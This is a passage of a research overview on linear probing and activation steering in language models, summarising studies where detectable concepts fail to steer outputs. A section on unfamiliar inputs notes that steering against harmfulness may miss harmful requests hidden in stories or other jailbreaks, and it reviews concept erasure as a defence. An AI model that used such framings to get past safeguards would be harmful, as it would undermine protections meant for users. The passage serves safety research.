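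*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar gap when steering Llama 3.1 8B on prompts with conflicting instructions. The direction with the strongest linear separation had a success score of only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition, while the average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, scored 0.530. Another probe direction scored 0.276, but 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops, which the automatic check partly counted as successes.

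Restricting a probe to directions that affect the model can narrow the gap between how well it detects a concept and how well it steers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) did this for 50 concepts. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe uses therefore seems to have little effect on the output.

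*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured whether a concept could be decoded from the hidden state using the model's own output step. The measure predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Concepts that were present but not aligned with the output did not respond to steering. But the measure requires a concept that corresponds to a particular next word, so it is hard to apply to behaviours such as sycophancy.

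A subspace that separates concepts well is sometimes useless for steering. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probes could detect a type of failure on medical questions, but their confidence did not correlate with the effect of steering (r = −0.002). About 88% of the signal that distinguished the failures was shared with computation the model needed for the task, and erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. *Representation Without Control* (2026) likewise found that a concept about financial gains and losses could be read from Gemma but did not control its numerical answers. These failures are evidence against the interventions tested, but another layer, direction or type of output might give a different result.

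### Steering on unfamiliar inputs

Even successful steering may act on something other than the intended concept. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If the harmful examples contain more violent words, the direction may partly represent vocabulary. Steering along it could make the model refuse similar requests but still answer the same requests when they are hidden in a story. It could also make the model refuse harmless questions about crime novels.

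Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, raise this objection for safety training. They argue that an intervention on the right concept should also work against unfamiliar jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Harmful concepts can be erased without damaging useful behaviour in a linear setting, but the paper shows that this is not possible in the general non-linear case. Good separation on the training examples therefore does not guarantee a faithful intervention.

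Their remedy changes the training data so that the model reasons about which unsafe concepts a request contains before deciding how to respond. This simplifies the boundary between harmful and harmless representations, and linear erasure then makes both familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks less successful. The result is useful for building safer models and shows that training can make a concept easier to isolate, but it doesn't show that the concept was already that easy to isolate in the original model.

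Interventions can also be non-linear. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) encodes a hidden state without the concept, then decodes it with a chosen value of the concept. As a test of localisation, this method has the same problem as the flexible non-linear maps discussed earlier.

A more direct check of a linear subspace is to estimate it on one kind of text and steer on another. A subspace for harmfulness estimated from direct requests should also work on stories, other languages and indirect questions, and should not change how the model responds to harmless texts with similar vocabulary. If it works only on direct requests, the researcher can control the model on those requests but has not yet found a subspace for harmfulness.
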